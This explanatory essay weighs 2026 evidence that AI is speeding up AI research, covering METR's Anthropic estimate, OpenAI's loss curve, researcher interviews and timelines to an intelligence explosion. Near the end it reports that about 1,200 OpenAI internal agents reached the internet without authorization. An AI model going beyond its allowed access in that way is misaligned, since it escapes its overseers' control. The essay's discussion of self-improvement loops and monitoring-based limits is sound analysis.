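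In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. It shouldn't carry much weight, because METR considered the polls very loose evidence and Cotra's figure depends on how much experiments matter relative to labor. If labor counted for twice as much as experiments, a threefold increase in output would take only about five times the labor.

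Even a tenfold gain may not be enough for the loop to sustain itself. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend in METR's chart as 29 points a year. If AI had contributed nothing a year earlier, a tenfold gain in labor over 29 points would average about 8 percent per point. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop needs about 15 percent per point when *r* is 1, roughly twice as much. With an *r* of about 2, 8 percent would be enough. This comparison assumes that Anthropic's index has about the same scale as the original. It also treats labor as the whole of research effort, which makes the loop look stronger. However, an average over a year could hide a stronger effect in the last few months, as AI took over more of the work.

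Davidson's conclusions fit this fairly well. He says METR's findings moved him strongly toward expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion once that happens. He now thinks the first stage of the loop is much stronger, because a moderate improvement in the models supplied a lot more labor. On the second stage, the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent AI from speeding up progress at all. It doesn't rule out a shortage that starts to limit the speedup later, which he always found more plausible.

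Davidson also argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should instead raise their estimate of the third stage, because progress must then have become easier for some other reason. This inference seems hasty, because a lab's progress also speeds up for a while when it adopts a method that a competitor already uses. Such a speedup is little evidence of how hard the next new method will be to find.

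### Other explanations for Anthropic's speedup

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread that now also covers METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) proposes something like borrowed progress. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that to AI doing research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling may be the same one OpenAI had a year earlier.

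This is a good explanation of how the speedup began, and it is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is less convincing for October 2026, since METR had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the speedup to AI. Outsiders can't see why METR concluded this, but they can watch Anthropic's future scores. These should keep rising at the new, faster rate if Anthropic has merely caught up, whereas the rate should increase again if the feedback loop is strengthening.

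The data so far don't settle whether the pace of progress has doubled. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data quite well. On that reading, part of the apparent doubling in pace came from one unusually large step.

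### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Tests of ability become less useful for comparing models as scores approach perfect. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) therefore proposes that developers compare models' pretraining loss before any reinforcement learning. This loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The paper uses log-perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower values are better.

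Pachocki published OpenAI's own record, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The table's last column converts these values to a typical probability for the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms and counts by token, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
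| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but a model that predicts code slightly better at every token may have learned something difficult about how programs work.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, which is seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent rate and nearly three years at the old one.

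This change is remarkable because, under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last. If computing power grows steadily, the decline should therefore slow. Something else must have changed, such as how fast OpenAI increased the size of its training runs or how good its methods were. Reinforcement learning can't explain the change, because pretraining loss doesn't include it.

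In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the steep line and calls it "the null hypothesis to beat." OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its backlog of human ideas to computing power it had already accumulated. On this account, the line mostly reflects overdue progress, and gw thinks METR should have said so.

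OpenAI's numbers support gw. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5, and its loss was 0.08 lower. That is more than the slow line falls in three years, so the period before 2026 looks like a burst of progress followed by a long stall. During that burst, people working without AI researchers lowered the loss at at least about half the 2026 rate. The sevenfold figure compares a recovery with a stall, so it is a poor estimate of how much AI contributes. AI may still have helped with the recovery. If the loss keeps falling this fast after the backlog has run out, gw's account will be much harder to defend.

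Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. But mathematicians can check a proof as soon as they have it in Lean, while researchers have to test a new training method in experiments, perhaps large ones.

Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A loop that worked mainly by improving reinforcement learning could therefore leave the loss curve unchanged.

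The loss curve may also soon become harder to interpret, because if labs adopt limits based partly on loss, a flatter curve would no longer be good evidence that the self-improvement loop had weakened. Pachocki suggested that each lab commit to such limits and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he supports shared measures but lists drawbacks of relying on loss, including that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A lab held back by a loss limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better ways to train.

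### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, before any of this acceleration was visible. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading labs.

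These numbers don't represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looking for those who had written about self-improvement or attended workshops on related subjects, and 25 accepted. Ten of the 25 were found through personal contacts and referrals. Participants who called something a severe risk were also not necessarily predicting it. The interviews are better evidence of how the groups differ, though the gap could be explained by lab researchers' access to unreleased models or by their choice to work at companies whose plans assume rapid progress.

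Seventeen of the interviewees expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly for internal or government use. That prediction has already held up, since METR needed data on unreleased models to see Anthropic's acceleration clearly.

Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. A simple calculation gives about the same date. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days. If "days" means three working days, and the length doubles every 131 days, as METR's time horizons have since 2023, AI would reach projects of sixty working days in about April 2028. But a sixty-day project also requires someone to notice in the third week that the original question was a bad one. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence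 explosion"* that Chan and colleagues say limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent an explosion.

Others have shorter timelines. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The dispute about *r* is about whether it compounds, and the calculation with Anthropic's index gives some reason to doubt that it does yet.

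Ege Erdil, whose central estimate of *r* for computer chess was below 1, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Though he was on the skeptical side of the debate, he still put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent.

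Forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI would help with AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's estimate was about 2. This is a good reason to take short timelines for automation more seriously, but a weaker reason to expect a runaway, because AI's help to researchers is only the first stage of Davidson's loop. Nobody has yet been able to test a forecast of what happens once people no longer do the research.

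### Whether the singularity has begun

No one who presented the main evidence from 2026 claims that the singularity has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn of a possible intelligence explosion, and Cotra claims only that AI is dramatically accelerating research. Others claim that the singularity has begun, and they use the word in different senses.

Later events don't support Sam Altman's 2025 claim that we were past the event horizon, by which he meant a point of no return. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its internal agents reached the internet without authorization. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The machines don't yet keep the process going by themselves, though competition may make companies unwilling to stop for long, since each fears that the others won't.

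Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines, generation after generation. Anthropic's models contribute a great deal to their successors, so recursive self-improvement has begun if the definition allows human involvement. But people still make the most important contributions to training, and the only acceleration on record is a doubling of pace at one company, with a wide margin of error. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a stricter definition, in which the process eventually sustains itself without human intervention, and no lab has shown anything like that.

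*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* is right that groups of people and agents now do work neither could do alone. But calling this an explosion requires evidence that each improvement in these groups makes the next one arrive sooner, and Anthropic redacted the best data on that question.

A singularity in Vinge's sense requires intelligence greater than ours and a future that our models can't handle. His description already fits part of mathematics, where AI has surpassed people in some areas and hardly anyone understands the Lean-certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. It doesn't fit AI research, because people at Anthropic can still explain to METR what their numbers mean. Outsiders can't follow the company's work mainly because it is confidential, and a lab could change that by publishing a document.
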